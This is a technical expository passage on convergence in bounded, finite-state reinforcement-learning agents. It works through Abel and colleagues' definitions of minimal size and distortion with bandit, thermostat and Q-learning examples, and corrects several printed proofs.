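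A memory of $b$ bits has $2^b$ states, so we can measure memory in either unit. Neither function may depend on the time, so a machine that needs a clock must use some of its states to store one. Berg and colleagues note that if the clock doesn't count toward the machine's memory, two states are enough to solve the two-armed bandit, and three are enough to tell two known coins apart with as small an error as we like. But the clock in these solutions counts without limit, so no finite memory could hold it. The same rule applies to bounded agents, since $\pi$ and $u$ don't depend on $t$.

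### What a coin toss can do for a small memory

Abel and colleagues let the policy choose actions at random but require the update rule to be deterministic, and they acknowledge that this excludes some agents. A program that uses pseudorandom numbers still fits the definition, because the generator is deterministic and its current value is part of the agent state. A program that uses a physical source of randomness to decide what to remember doesn't fit, unless we treat the random bits as observations from the environment. An agent can partly get around the restriction by using its own randomly chosen action as a coin toss, because the update rule receives the latest action, but then it has to take that action.

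A three-state machine shows why randomness matters. A coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and the two biases are equally likely beforehand. The machine observes an endless series of tosses and has to guess the coin's bias. Its states are "low", "middle" and "high". Heads moves it up one state and tails moves it down one, except that it stays in "high" after heads and in "low" after tails.

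With the coin that favours heads, the machine spends 81/91 of its time in "high", 9/91 in "middle" and 1/91 in "low". If it guesses "mostly heads" in "high", "mostly tails" in "low" and either one in "middle", it is wrong 6.0% of the time, averaged over the two coins.

Now suppose the machine leaves an end state with a probability of only 1/100 when a toss would take it out. It then spends almost all its time at the ends and is wrong 1.3% of the time. As the probability of leaving approaches zero, the error approaches $1/82$, or 1.2%.

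No three-state machine can do better than that. Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2020), in *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules*, give the general limit, which Hellman and Cover proved. For coins with probabilities $p > q$ of heads, the error of an $S$-state machine is at least

$$\frac{1}{1 + \gamma^{(S-1)/2}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{p(1-q)}{q(1-p)},$$

and randomised machines can come as close to this as we like.

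Randomness helps because it makes some transitions very rare. In a deterministic machine that takes these coin tosses as input, any transition that a toss can cause has probability at least 0.1. To make the machine wait for stronger evidence, the designer has to add states that count tosses. The randomised machine needs no extra states, but it takes about 111 tosses on average to leave the wrong end state.

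For any number of states, Hellman and Cover found problems in which every deterministic machine does little better than guessing, while a randomised one of the same size is almost always right. Berg and colleagues explain that for any fixed pair of coins that can each land either way, a deterministic machine can match a randomised one if it has some fixed multiple of the states. But they prove that this multiple grows without limit as one of the coins gets closer to always landing the same way. They add in their survey that randomness doesn't help much in estimating a coin's bias, where it doesn't change how fast the squared error shrinks as states are added.

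A machine that only draws conclusions never benefits from randomising its answers, as opposed to its transitions, because at least one of the answers it mixes does as well as the mixture. But randomising can help an agent such as the absent-minded driver, who has only one state and can reach the second exit only by choosing at random.

### What a count of states leaves out

The number of states doesn't measure how long an agent takes to compute each update or how much experience it needs. Berg and colleagues describe a problem in which each example is a string of $d$ random bits, labelled by whether the number of ones in certain hidden positions is odd or even. Raz proved that finding the positions requires either a number of bits of memory that grows with $d^2$ or a number of examples that grows exponentially with $d$.

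The number of possible states is also too large to constrain a modern system much. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has up to $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ states, a number about 4.8 billion digits long. The network must eventually return to an earlier state, but the size of its state set doesn't guarantee a repeat in any run we could observe.

### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian put the limit on time. Their agent program $l$ runs on an architecture $M$, which takes the program's internal state and latest percept and returns a new internal state and an action. This much resembles a bounded agent. But $M$ can execute only a fixed number of instructions in each time step, and if the program hasn't reached a decision by then, the action may be to do nothing. A program $l^*$ is *bounded-optimal* if no other program that the machine can run has a higher expected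 value:

$$V(l^*, M, \mathbf{E}) \ge V(l, M, \mathbf{E}) \quad \text{for every } l \in \mathcal{L}_M.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs for $M$, and $V$ is the expected value over a set $\mathbf{E}$ of environments with known probabilities. An optimal program always exists if $\mathcal{L}_M$ is finite. For example, a computer with 8 megabytes of program memory has $2^{26}$ bits, so it has at most $2^{2^{26}}$ possible programs, and at least one must be the best at tournament chess.

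One of their examples has three decision rules, with expected rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and running times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds. A deadline arrives at a random moment within ten seconds, and the agent then acts on the best answer it has finished. Running only the slowest rule gives an expected reward of $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$. Running the fastest rule and then the middle one gives 0.25, and no other program does better. On a machine twice as fast, the slowest rule alone gives 0.455 and the other program only 0.375. The best program has changed, even though the faster machine has no more states than the slower one.

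In a simulated mail sorter, the best sequence of neural networks outperformed the best single network by about 7% on the same hardware.

Bounded optimality can also limit an agent's memory. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Neyman about the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When players without such limits play a known number of rounds, always defecting is the only equilibrium. But an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if each player is a finite-state machine whose number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

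Bounded optimality is limited because each result applies to one machine and one set of environments, and because the definition doesn't explain how to find the best program. Russell and Subramanian therefore also propose a looser standard, which a program meets if, when run on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would match every rival on the original machine. They analyse a separate learning algorithm that builds the agent's program, but leave open how the definition applies to an agent that learns as it acts.

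### Putting a price on information

*A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments* (Ortega, 2010) replaces the fixed limit with a penalty for using resources. The thesis first shows why exact planning is infeasible. With two actions, two observations and one action per second, planning one minute ahead involves about $4.4 \times 10^{35}$ decision points.

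Ortega treats decision-making as changing an initial distribution $P_0$ over options into a new one, $P$, and charges for the change in bits:

$$\sum_x P(x)\,U(x) - \alpha \sum_x P(x) \log_2 \frac{P(x)}{P_0(x)}.$$

The first sum is expected utility. The second is the *relative entropy* between the two distributions, and $\alpha$ is the utility subtracted per bit. The best choice is $P(x) \propto P_0(x)\,2^{U(x)/\alpha}$. The thesis writes the last factor as $\exp(U(x)/\alpha)$, which doesn't match its base-2 logarithms.

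Suppose an agent chooses between two arms known to be worth 0.4 and 0.8, with an initial distribution of half and half and a penalty of 0.4 per bit. The weights are $2^1$ and $2^2$, so the agent plays the better arm two-thirds of the time. Its expected reward is 0.667, and subtracting the penalty of 0.033 leaves 0.634. Always playing the better arm would incur the penalty for a full bit and leave only 0.4. Under the printed formula, the agent would play the better arm 73% of the time, which would leave 0.628.

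This approach trades reward against effort smoothly and doesn't depend on the details of any machine, but it is unclear whether bits measure effort. Ortega calls the link between information and computing time speculative, but supports it with an example. An algorithm looks for the largest of ten shuffled numbers and stops after checking some of them. The relative entropy between its initial and final distributions is almost exactly proportional to the number of comparisons.

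The pattern doesn't hold for longer lists. With 1,000 numbers, 9 comparisons yield about 2.0 bits, 99 yield about 5.3, and all 999 yield 9.97. If resource use is assumed to be proportional to bits, the last 900 comparisons therefore use less than the first 99. This fits Ortega's remark that the time a full search takes grows exponentially with the number of bits it yields.

The agents in Ortega's thesis also differ from bounded agents in that each agent's state is a tape of every past action and observation, so the agent can never return to an earlier state. A penalty on information discourages some behaviour, but it doesn't produce the recurring states that Abel and colleagues need to define convergence.

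## When behaviour has converged

A gambler comparing two slot machines has to remember how each one has paid, but can forget the results after choosing one for good. Abel and colleagues use this drop in required memory to define convergence without referring to environment states. They say an agent's behaviour has converged in an environment when the number of agent states needed to produce its future behaviour can no longer decrease.

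### Minimal size and limiting size

The *minimal size* of an agent $\lambda$ in an environment $e$ from time $t$ is

$$c_t(\lambda,e) = \min\big\{ n : \forall h \in \mathcal{H}^{\lambda,e}_{t:\infty}\ \ \exists \lambda_n \in \Lambda_n\ \ \forall h' \in \mathcal{H}^{\lambda,e}_h\ \ \lambda(hh') = \lambda_n(hh') \big\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{H}^{\lambda,e}_{t:\infty}$ contains the realizable histories of at least $t$ steps, $\mathcal{H}^{\lambda,e}_h$ contains the continuations that could follow $h$, and $\Lambda_n$ contains the bounded agents with $n$ states. In words, $n$ is large enough if, for every realizable history $h$ of at least $t$ steps, there is an $n$-state machine that matches $\lambda$ after every possible continuation of $h$. The minimal size is the smallest such $n$, and the *limiting size* is

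$$c_\infty(\lambda,e) = \lim_{t\to\infty} c_t(\lambda,e).$$

Because "for every history" comes before "there is a machine", the machine can depend on the history. Suppose a player settles on arm 1 in some runs and on arm 2 in others. Once the player has settled, a one-state machine can match its behaviour in any run, but runs that settle on different arms need different machines.

In the formula as printed, the small machine $\lambda_n$ receives the whole of $hh'$, so it may need extra states to process $h$ before it has anything to match. For example, a bandit player might choose arm 1 with probability 0.5 on each of its first two steps and 0.9 on every later step. After one step, two states describe the rest of its behaviour: one for the remaining even choice and one for choosing arm 1 with probability 0.9 from then on. But a two-state machine that starts at the beginning can't be in the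 first of these states after one step, because both states lead only to the second. The printed formula therefore gives the sequence 3, 3, 1, 1, and so on.

If the small machine instead starts fresh at the end of $h$, the condition becomes $\lambda(hh') = \lambda_n(h')$ and the sequence is 3, 2, 1, 1. This reading fits Abel and colleagues' explanation that minimal size measures how far one could compress the agent from the current time on. The sizes below assume a fresh start.

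### Why the sequence always settles

Let $m(h)$ be the fewest states a machine needs if it starts afresh after $h$. Then $c_t$ is the largest value of $m(h)$ among realizable histories of at least $t$ steps.

No $m(h)$ can exceed $|\lambda|$, the number of states $\lambda$ has, because a copy of $\lambda$ can start in whatever state $\lambda$ has reached after $h$. Moving from $t$ to $t+1$ removes the histories of exactly $t$ steps and adds none, so the largest value can't rise. Since this value is always a whole number from 1 to $|\lambda|$, it can fall at most $|\lambda| - 1$ times before it stays constant, so the limit always exists.

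A machine that works after $h$ also works after any continuation of $h$, provided it starts in the state it would have reached by then. So $m(h)$ never rises during a run, and we can find $c_t$ by checking only the histories of exactly $t$ steps.

### The five-state player

The five-state bandit player from the previous section tries each arm once and then commits to one. Suppose each arm sometimes pays 1 and sometimes 0.

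We find the minimal size at the start by grouping the player's states by the arm they play, then splitting any group whose members can lead to different groups after the same reward. "Start" and "Keep 1" play arm 1, while "Lost", "Won" and "Keep 2" play arm 2. "Start" leads to the arm-2 group and "Keep 1" doesn't, so they separate. "Lost" leads to arm 2 only after a reward of 1, "Won" never does, and "Keep 2" always does, so these three also separate. No two states can merge, so $c_0 = 5$.

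After one step the player is in "Lost" or "Won". From "Lost" it may still need "Keep 1" and "Keep 2", which makes three states including "Lost" itself. From "Won" it needs only "Keep 1", which makes two. $c_1$ is the larger of these numbers, so $c_1 = 3$. After two steps the player has committed, and one state is enough. The sequence is 5, 3, 1, 1, and so on.

Minimal size also depends on the environment. If arm 2 always pays, "Lost" always leads to "Keep 2". The player plays arm 2 in both states, so the states can merge. The same player's sequence is then 4, 2, 1, 1.

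### Bandits and MDPs

Abel and colleagues check that their definition agrees with the usual idea of convergence in familiar problems. If, from some time on, a bandit agent chooses its arm from one fixed distribution regardless of its history, its limiting size is 1, because a one-state machine with that distribution matches it. Their published proof is longer and assumes that a bandit has only one possible observation, which would prevent the agent from seeing the reward from an arm. The result doesn't depend on that assumption.

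The condition is also stricter than it needs to be. The five-state player has a limiting size of 1 but doesn't meet the condition, because the player ends on different arms in different runs, so no single distribution fits every late history.

Suppose that an agent in an MDP eventually chooses its actions using only the last observation. A machine that stores this observation can match the agent, so the limiting size is at most $|\mathcal{O}|$, the number of observations. The limiting size is smaller if the agent acts the same way after several different observations. In its usual room, the working thermostat has a limiting size of 2, and the jammed one has a limiting size of 1. If an agent uses its last $k$ observations, the bound is $|\mathcal{O}|^k$, which is $2^3 = 8$ for a thermostat that uses its last three readings.

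### What a converged agent may still be doing

Every bounded agent converges in this sense because the limit always exists, so saying that an agent has converged is uninformative. The useful facts are its limiting size and how long it takes to reach that size.

Even these two numbers can be misleading. Consider a player that stays on an arm while it pays and switches as soon as it doesn't. It needs both of its two states after every history, so its sequence is 2, 2, 2, and so on. By the definition, it has converged before its first move, although it keeps switching arms forever. With arms that pay 40% and 80% of the time, it earns 0.7 per step in the long run. The five-state player has a smaller limiting size but earns only 0.592 on the same arms.

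An agent's minimal size includes the states it needs for counting. Abel and colleagues describe an agent that alternates between two actions for ten steps and then repeats one action forever, and they give its initial minimal size as 2. But two states are too few to keep track of ten steps. Unless the environment signals the tenth step, the agent needs ten states if it goes on repeating its tenth action, and eleven if it switches to the other one.

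The definition also counts in full histories that almost never happen. Suppose a player uses arm 1 until its first reward and arm 2 from then on, and arm 1 gives a reward 40% of the time. The probability of no reward in $t$ steps is $0.6^t$, which is about 1 in 27,000 after twenty steps but never zero. After such a history the player still needs both states, so $c_t = 2$ for every $t$. But with probability one a reward arrives, after 2.5 plays on average, and the player then needs only one state.

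Abel and colleagues require convergence to be uniform across all realizable histories, but they acknowledge that this is a choice and that other versions are easy to derive. One version follows $m(h)$ along a single run. Because $m(h)$ never rises during a run, it always settles, though possibly at a different value in each run. It settles at 1 with probability one for the player waiting for its first reward, and stays at 2 for the player that keeps switching.

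This version also has a weakness, because "with probability one" sets no time limit. Suppose the waiting player needs twenty rewards in a row before it moves to arm 2. It then has 21 states and takes about 150 million plays on average to move. An observer of a million plays would very probably see only arm 1 and conclude that the player had settled there. Neither version of the size can be determined from a finite record of behaviour, and Abel and colleagues leave efficient ways of estimating it to future work.

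### When the environment is finite too

Limiting size measures how much memory the agent's later behaviour needs, but doesn't describe the behaviour itself. If the environment also has finitely many states, we can say much more.

Let $x$ be the environment's state and $s$ the agent's, and let $p(x', o \mid x, a)$ be the probability that the environment moves to $x'$ and emits $o$ after action $a$. The pair $(x, s)$ then changes according to

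$$\Pr(x', s' \mid x, s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{o\,:\,u(s,a,o) = s'} p(x', o \mid x, a).$$

The next pair depends only on the current pair, so the pairs form a *Markov chain*. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2024) points out that the agent state alone generally doesn't have this property. In the room with the hidden window, for instance, the chance that the thermostat moves from "cold" to "warm" depends on whether the window is open. *Stochastic Finite State Control of POMDPs with LTL Specifications* (Ahmadi, Sharan and Burdick, 2020) builds the same joint chain for controllers that update their memory at random. The argument therefore also covers agents that Abel and colleagues' definition excludes.

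A *recurrent class* is a set of pairs that the chain can't leave and in which it can get from any pair to any other. The chain eventually enters such a class with probability one, because from any of the $N$ pairs it can reach one within $N$ steps. Let $q > 0$ be the smallest probability of doing so within $N$ steps, over all starting pairs. The probability of still being outside every recurrent class after $kN$ steps is at most $(1-q)^k$, which shrinks to zero as $k$ grows.

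Once inside, the chain visits every pair in the class infinitely often, as *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes. The share of time it spends in each pair approaches a fixed value, and these values form the class's *stationary distribution*. In some classes the chain moves through a fixed cycle of phases. In the others, the probability that the chain is in a given pair at time *t* also approaches that pair's share as *t* grows.

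| Agent and environment | Limiting size | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Five-state player, arms paying 40% and 80% | 1 | Arm 1 forever with probability 0.52, otherwise arm 2 forever |
| Player that switches when an arm doesn't pay, same arms | 2 | Arm 1 for 25% of steps and arm 2 for 75% |
| Working thermostat in its usual room | 2 | "Warm" for 80% of steps and "cold" for 20% |
| Working thermostat in a room that always warms when heated and always cools when not | 2 | "Cold", "warm", "cold", "warm" forever |

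Only the first of these agents settles into a single state. The others settle into a distribution or a cycle, and their limiting sizes aren't enough to tell which.

A finite-state bandit player generally loses some reward whether or not it commits to an arm, but *Bounded Rationality in Las Vegas* gives exceptions for special bandits. If the best arm always gives a reward, a player that leaves each arm at its first failure will eventually stay on the best one.

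The environment may also contain other agents. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) uses the fact that when each player's choices depend only on a fixed number of recent rounds, their joint play forms a finite Markov chain. For example, suppose two players in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma each copy the other's last move. If one starts by cooperating and the other by defecting, they swap moves every round forever.

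### What a learned table converges to

The joint chain also determines what Q-learning converges to when it uses agent states in place of environment states. Sinha and colleagues consider a learner that gathers experience with a fixed policy $\mu$. They assume that the joint chain converges, that every pair of agent state and action keeps occurring, and that the step sizes meet Watkins and Dayan's conditions. The table then converges to the optimal values of an artificial MDP whose states are the agent states. Its reward for action $a$ in agent state $s$ is an average over the environment states that occur together with $s$:

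$$r_\mu(s,a) = \sum_x r(x,a)\, \zeta_\mu(x \mid s),$$

where $\zeta_\mu$ is the limiting distribution of the joint chain. The average depends on $\mu$, so the limit does too.

For example, a machine with two buttons might pay 1 whenever a player presses a different button from last time. A learner with only one agent state gathers experience by pressing left 90% of the time. Since the previous press was usually left, right pays 0.9 on average and left pays 0.1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the table converges to 9 for right and 8.2 for left. A player who follows the table presses right every time and earns nothing after the first press. If the learner had mostly pressed right while gathering experience, left would have had the higher value in the table.

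*Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2025) extends the result to learners that receive a bonus for acting randomly. With a common form of the bonus, the learned policy chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $\beta$ controls how strongly the policy favours actions with higher learned values $Q$. For $\beta = 1$, the player presses right 69% of the time and is rewarded on 43% of presses. That is close to the 50% it would get by tossing a fair coin, the best a player without memory or a clock can do here.

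A bounded agent cannot keep shrinking its step size as these theorems require, so if it keeps learning, new rewards keep changing its table. *A Distributional Analysis of Sampling-Based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) studies this case for an MDP, with a constant step size $\alpha$ and an update to every entry at each step. The table never stops changing, but the probability distribution over its values converges to a unique stationary distribution.

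The proof runs two tables from different starting points on the same random samples. At each step, the largest gap between them is multiplied by at most $1 - \alpha + \alpha\gamma$, so the starting point eventually stops mattering. The paper misprints this factor as $1 + \alpha - \alpha\gamma$, which is greater than 1 and would let the gap grow. *Constant Stepsize Q-learning* (2024) proves a similar result for the table and the latest data together, when the data come from a Markov chain.

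For example, suppose a single arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, and the learner moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new reward. The estimate averages 0.8 in the long run but keeps fluctuating around that value, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. Both theorems allow the entries to be any real numbers. A bounded learner has to round them, so it forms a finite joint chain with any finite environment, and the earlier argument about recurrent classes applies directly.

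### Environments with endless histories

Reproducing the general environment function $e$ may require infinitely many states. The joint chain then has infinitely many pairs and may have no recurrent class. Abel and colleagues call the question of what standard agents converge to in such environments "open (and perhaps unanswerable)".

Even a thermostat can fail to approach a stationary distribution. Suppose a room is cold for one step, warm for two, cold for four, warm for eight and so on, whatever the heater does. The working thermostat needs both its states after every history, so its minimal size is always 2. But the share of time it has spent in "cold" rises to about two-thirds by the end of each long cold spell and falls to about one-third by the end of the next warm one, so this share has no long-run average.

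An infinite environment doesn't always have this effect. In one of Sinha and colleagues' examples from 2024, an agent moves along an endless row of cells. The correct action earns 1 and moves it to the next cell, while the wrong one loses 1 and sends it back to the first. The correct actions follow a pattern that never repeats. If a deterministic bounded agent keeps making mistakes, it returns to the first cell infinitely often. It has finitely many states, so it eventually arrives there in the same state as on an earlier visit, and from then on it repeats the same cycle forever.

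## When performance has converged

Researchers often say that an agent has converged when its learning curve, a plot of its reward over time, levels off. The simplest exact version of this requires performance $v(\lambda,e \mid h)$ to eventually be the same after every history, which rules out the working thermostat. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the thermostat's performance is 7.1 whenever the room is warm and 6.6 whenever it is cold, so its performance moves between these values forever, even though nothing about the device changes.

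The test is too strict because it counts ordinary changes in the agent's situation as a failure to converge. In an MDP, we could avoid this by comparing performance only across visits to the same environment state. A general environment has no such states, so Abel and colleagues again use the agent's states instead.

### Return visits to an agent state

Let $\vec{u}(h)$ be the agent's state after history $h$. The following set contains every way in which the agent can leave a state at time $t$ or later and be in the same state again afterwards:

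$$\mathcal{H}^{\circ}_t = \{(h,h') : hh' \text{ is realizable},\ |h| \ge t,\ |h'| > 0,\ \vec{u}(h) = \vec{u}(hh')\}.$$

The *distortion* from time $t$ is the largest gap in performance between two such visits, and the *limiting distortion* is its limit:

$$\delta_t(\lambda,e) = \sup_{(h,h') \in \mathcal{H}^{\circ}_t} \big| v(\lambda,e \mid h) - v(\lambda,e \mid hh') \big|, \qquad \delta_\infty(\lambda,e) = \lim_{t\to\infty} \delta_t(\lambda,e).$$

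The thermostat performs equally well on every visit to a given state, "cold" or "warm", so its distortion is zero from the start.

There is always a return visit to measure, because an agent with $n$ states must be in the same state at two of any $n+1$ moments.

As with minimal size, increasing $t$ only removes cases, so the distortion never rises. Since it can't fall below zero, it must converge. Abel and colleagues instead infer the limit from the fact that a bounded sequence always has a limit superior. That isn't enough by itself, because the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ... has a limit superior but no limit. But they had already proved that the distortion never rises, which completes the proof.

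Minimal size reaches its limit after finitely many steps because it is a whole number, but distortion may never reach its limit. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 on the first press, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on, and a one-state player presses it forever. If we score the player by its expected next reward, the distortion is $\delta_t = 2^{-(t+1)}$, which approaches zero but never reaches it. Abel and colleagues suspected that such cases exist but gave no example.

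### Agents that store the latest observation

Proposition 4.4 in the convergence paper gives a simple condition for zero distortion. It applies to an agent in an MDP whose state always reveals the latest observation:

$$u(s,a,o) = u(s',a',o') \ \Rightarrow\ o = o'.$$

In an MDP, the latest observation is the environment's state, so if the agent returns to an earlier agent state, the environment is also in the same state as before. The joint chain of environment and agent has then returned to an earlier state, so the future has the same probabilities and the performance is the same.

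The proposition covers every $t$ from 0 onwards, but it can fail at $t = 0$, because the starting state $s_0$ doesn't come from an observation. Suppose the thermostat starts in "cold" as usual but the room starts warm. Its performance is 6.89 at the start, because it heats a warm room for one step, and 6.6 on later visits to "cold". So $\delta_0 = 0.29$, but the distortion is zero from $t = 1$, so the limiting distortion is unaffected.

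In a bandit, the next reward depends only on the arm, so the agent state alone determines the probabilities of everything that follows. Every bounded agent therefore has zero distortion in every bandit, even if it doesn't store the observation and its behaviour hasn't settled. Proposition 4.3(a) reaches the same conclusion but unnecessarily assumes that the agent eventually chooses arms from one fixed distribution.

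When part of the environment is hidden, storing the latest observation may not be enough. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the room's window stays open or closed forever. Heating a cold room warms it with probability 0.8 if the window is closed and 0.2 if it is open. After a long run of cold readings, the window is almost certainly open, and the thermostat's expected next reward is close to $0.2 - 0.5 = -0.3$. After many quick recoveries, the window is almost certainly closed, and the expected next reward in "cold" is close to $0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$. Misleading runs of readings are always possible, and distortion, like minimal size, counts even histories that almost never happen, so it is 0.6 at every $t$. But with probability one, the readings eventually reveal whether the window is open, and the gap between late visits in the same run shrinks to zero.

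### A settled agent with permanent distortion

Proposition 4.3(b), which is supposed to connect the two kinds of convergence, is false as stated. The proposition is that if an agent in an MDP eventually follows one fixed policy that depends only on the latest observation, its limiting distortion is zero.

In one example, an MDP has two states, "left" and "right". The action "move" takes the agent to the other state, and "stay" keeps it where it is. A step earns −1 if it begins on the left and +1 if it begins on the right. The agent has one internal state and always moves. It follows a fixed policy from the first step, so it meets the proposition's condition, and its minimal size is always 1.

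Because the agent has only one state, it returns to that state at every later step. Its distortion is therefore the difference between its performance on the left and on the right, which depends on how we measure performance.

| Score | Performance on the left | Performance on the right | Distortion at every $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next reward only | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Discounted reward, $\gamma = 0.9$ | −0.53 | 0.53 | 1.05 |
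| Average reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The discounted values come from the alternating sum $1 - \gamma + \gamma^2 - \dots = 1/(1+\gamma)$. Scoring by the next reward is the special case $\gamma = 0$, which Abel and colleagues use in their examples.

Their proof is correct that the agent behaves the same way on both visits to an agent state. But it doesn't follow that performance is equal, because performance also depends on the state of the MDP. Here the agent moves on both visits, but from the left on one and from the right on the other. There appears to be no later version of the paper that corrects the proposition.

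The proposition becomes true if we add the condition from Proposition 4.4, that the agent's state reveals the latest observation. Switching to average reward isn't always enough. Suppose a one-state agent starts in a lobby where the reward is 0. At each step it stays in the lobby with probability 1/2, moves to a good room with probability 1/4, or moves to a bad room with probability 1/4. Once in a room it stays there forever, and its reward at each step is 1 in the good room and −1 in the bad room. Its expected average reward is 0 while it is in the lobby and 1 once it is in the good room. It could still be in the lobby after any number of steps, so its distortion stays at 1. Average reward solves the problem only if the agent can expect the same long-run average from every state it might be in, as in the left-right example.

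The always-moving agent also shows that distortion depends on an agent's internal states as well as its behaviour. If the agent has a second state, so that it remembers whether it is on the left or the right, but still moves from both, its actions are the same as before, but its distortion under the next-reward score drops from 2 to 0. The notation $\delta_t(\lambda,e)$ obscures this, because $\lambda$ usually denotes the function from histories to actions, and two agents with the same function can have different distortions. Minimal size doesn't have this ambiguity. One state is enough to reproduce this agent's behaviour, but two are needed to predict its next reward.

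### Bounded Q-learning

Proposition 4.5 states that a bounded version of Q-learning can have positive limiting distortion in an MDP. Abel and colleagues use the same left-right environment and a learner that keeps one table entry for "move" and one for "stay", shared across both positions. The learner explores, so every pair of position and action keeps occurring.

The proposition is true, but the printed proof doesn't establish it. The reward function gives −1 for a step from the first position, but the proof later gives +1 for that step and −1 for a step from the second position. The proof also compares two histories that both end in the second position, where the next reward would be the same.

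Correcting the signs isn't enough, because a learner that ignores its position may still record it indirectly. Suppose the learner estimates only the next reward and uses a step size of 1, so that each entry is the latest reward for that action. An entry of −1 for "move" means that the learner last moved away from the left and is now on the right, while +1 means that it is on the left. The position can therefore be inferred from the table, and the distortion is zero.

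The example works if the learner eventually stops updating its table. Suppose it sets its step size to zero after a thousand steps but still picks a random action 10% of the time. From then on, its agent state never changes, but exploration keeps taking it to both positions. Its distortion under the next-reward score is 2 forever.

A learner that stops updating may stop with the wrong values, but a bounded learner can't keep shrinking its step size forever, as Watkins and Dayan's theorem requires. Learners with convergence guarantees usually shrink it by counting. Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021), in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, remark that a practical agent must work with bounded memory. But their own Q-learning agent uses the step size

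$$\alpha = \frac{1 + 2\tau}{N + 2\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is how far ahead it plans and $N$ is the number of times it has tried the action in that state. With $\tau = 10$, the step size is 1 on the first try and about 0.02 on the thousandth. Since $N$ grows without limit, the agent isn't bounded in Abel and colleagues' sense.

The counter is rarely a practical obstacle, since a 64-bit counter would take more than 500 years to overflow at a billion visits per second. Rounding causes trouble much sooner. Suppose a learner estimates the value of a single arm that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0, using a step size of $1/n$ on the $n$th play. In exact arithmetic, the estimate is the average reward so far, and it converges to 0.8.

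If the estimate is stored as a standard 32-bit floating-point number, its possible values between 0.5 and 1 are $2^{-24}$ apart. A payment raises the estimate by about $0.2/n$, and a failure lowers it by about $0.8/n$. After roughly six million plays, the increases are less than half the spacing and round to zero, but the decreases don't, so the estimate falls. After about 21 million plays, the decreases also round to zero, and the estimate stays near 0.62.

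No bounded version of Q-learning can succeed with probability one in every MDP, even if its table only has to rank the actions correctly. This result, which has a short proof, partly answers the question that Abel and colleagues leave open about bounded Q-learning.

If a bounded learner's ranking settles correctly with probability one in a bandit whose arms pay 40% and 80% of the time, it has a positive probability of ranking the worse arm first forever when the arms are swapped. The learner's agent states form a finite Markov chain, so in the original bandit it ends up in a recurrent class, which it can't leave, and every state in that class must rank arm 2 first. Any sequence of rewards that can occur in one bandit can also occur in the other, though with a different probability. The learner can therefore reach the same class in the swapped bandit, and it can't leave it there either, even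 though arm 2 is now the worse arm.

This fits the finding in *Bounded Rationality in Las Vegas* that a finite-state player generally keeps losing some reward, though adding states can make the loss as small as we like. The remaining question is how close a learner with a given number of states can get to Watkins and Dayan's guarantee.

The difficulty comes from randomness. Vidal's *Q-Learning Convergence* gives convergence conditions for deterministic MDPs that don't include a shrinking step size. With no noise to average out, the learner can use a step size of 1 and replace each entry with its new target. Each full round of updates multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, apart from rounding. If rounding changes an entry by at most $\rho$, the error eventually falls to about $\rho/(1-\gamma)$ or less, which a bounded learner can achieve.

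### Converging at different times

Behaviour and performance can also converge at different times. For Proposition 4.6, Abel and colleagues define two convergence times:

$$t_\beta = \min\{t : |c_t - c_\infty| \le \beta\}, \qquad t_\epsilon = \min\{t : |\delta_t - \delta_\infty| \le \epsilon\}.$$

With $\beta = \epsilon = 0$, $t_\beta$ is the first time minimal size reaches its limit, and $t_\epsilon$ is the first time distortion does. According to the proposition, either time can come first, and the proof gives an example of each order. Both examples are scored by the next reward.

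In one example, a one-state agent always takes the same action. It receives a reward of 0 on each of the first ten steps and 1 on every later step. The agent's minimal size is 1 throughout, so its behaviour converges at time 0. Its performance is 0 during the first ten steps and 1 afterwards, so the distortion is 1 until $t = 10$ and 0 from then on.

The other example uses the agent from the previous section that alternates between two actions for ten steps and then repeats one forever. Every reward is zero, so distortion is zero from the start. If the repeated action differs from the tenth action, minimal size falls by one at each step, from eleven at $t = 0$ to one at $t = 10$.

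| Example | Behaviour converges ($t_\beta$) | Performance converges ($t_\epsilon$) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed action, rewards change after ten steps | 0 | 10 |
| Action pattern changes after ten steps, rewards fixed | 10 | 0 |

The printed proof swaps the two times in the first example, giving $t_\epsilon = 0$ and $t_\beta = 10$. It also defines the reward on the tenth step as 1 and the reward on every later step as both 0 and 1, although the calculation that follows makes the intended order clear. The headings of the two examples are swapped too. With these corrections, the examples prove the proposition.

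The order can also depend on the score. Under average reward, the fixed-action agent's performance is 1 after every history, because ten early zeros don't change a long-run average. Its distortion is therefore zero from the start, so both kinds of convergence happen at time 0.

### Predictable performance and good performance

Zero distortion means that an agent's state is enough to predict its performance, but the performance may be poor. A player that has settled on an arm that gives a reward 40% of the time has zero distortion, even when another arm gives one 80% of the time. So does the always-moving agent once it remembers its position, although its average reward is 0 and it could get 1 on every step by staying on the right.

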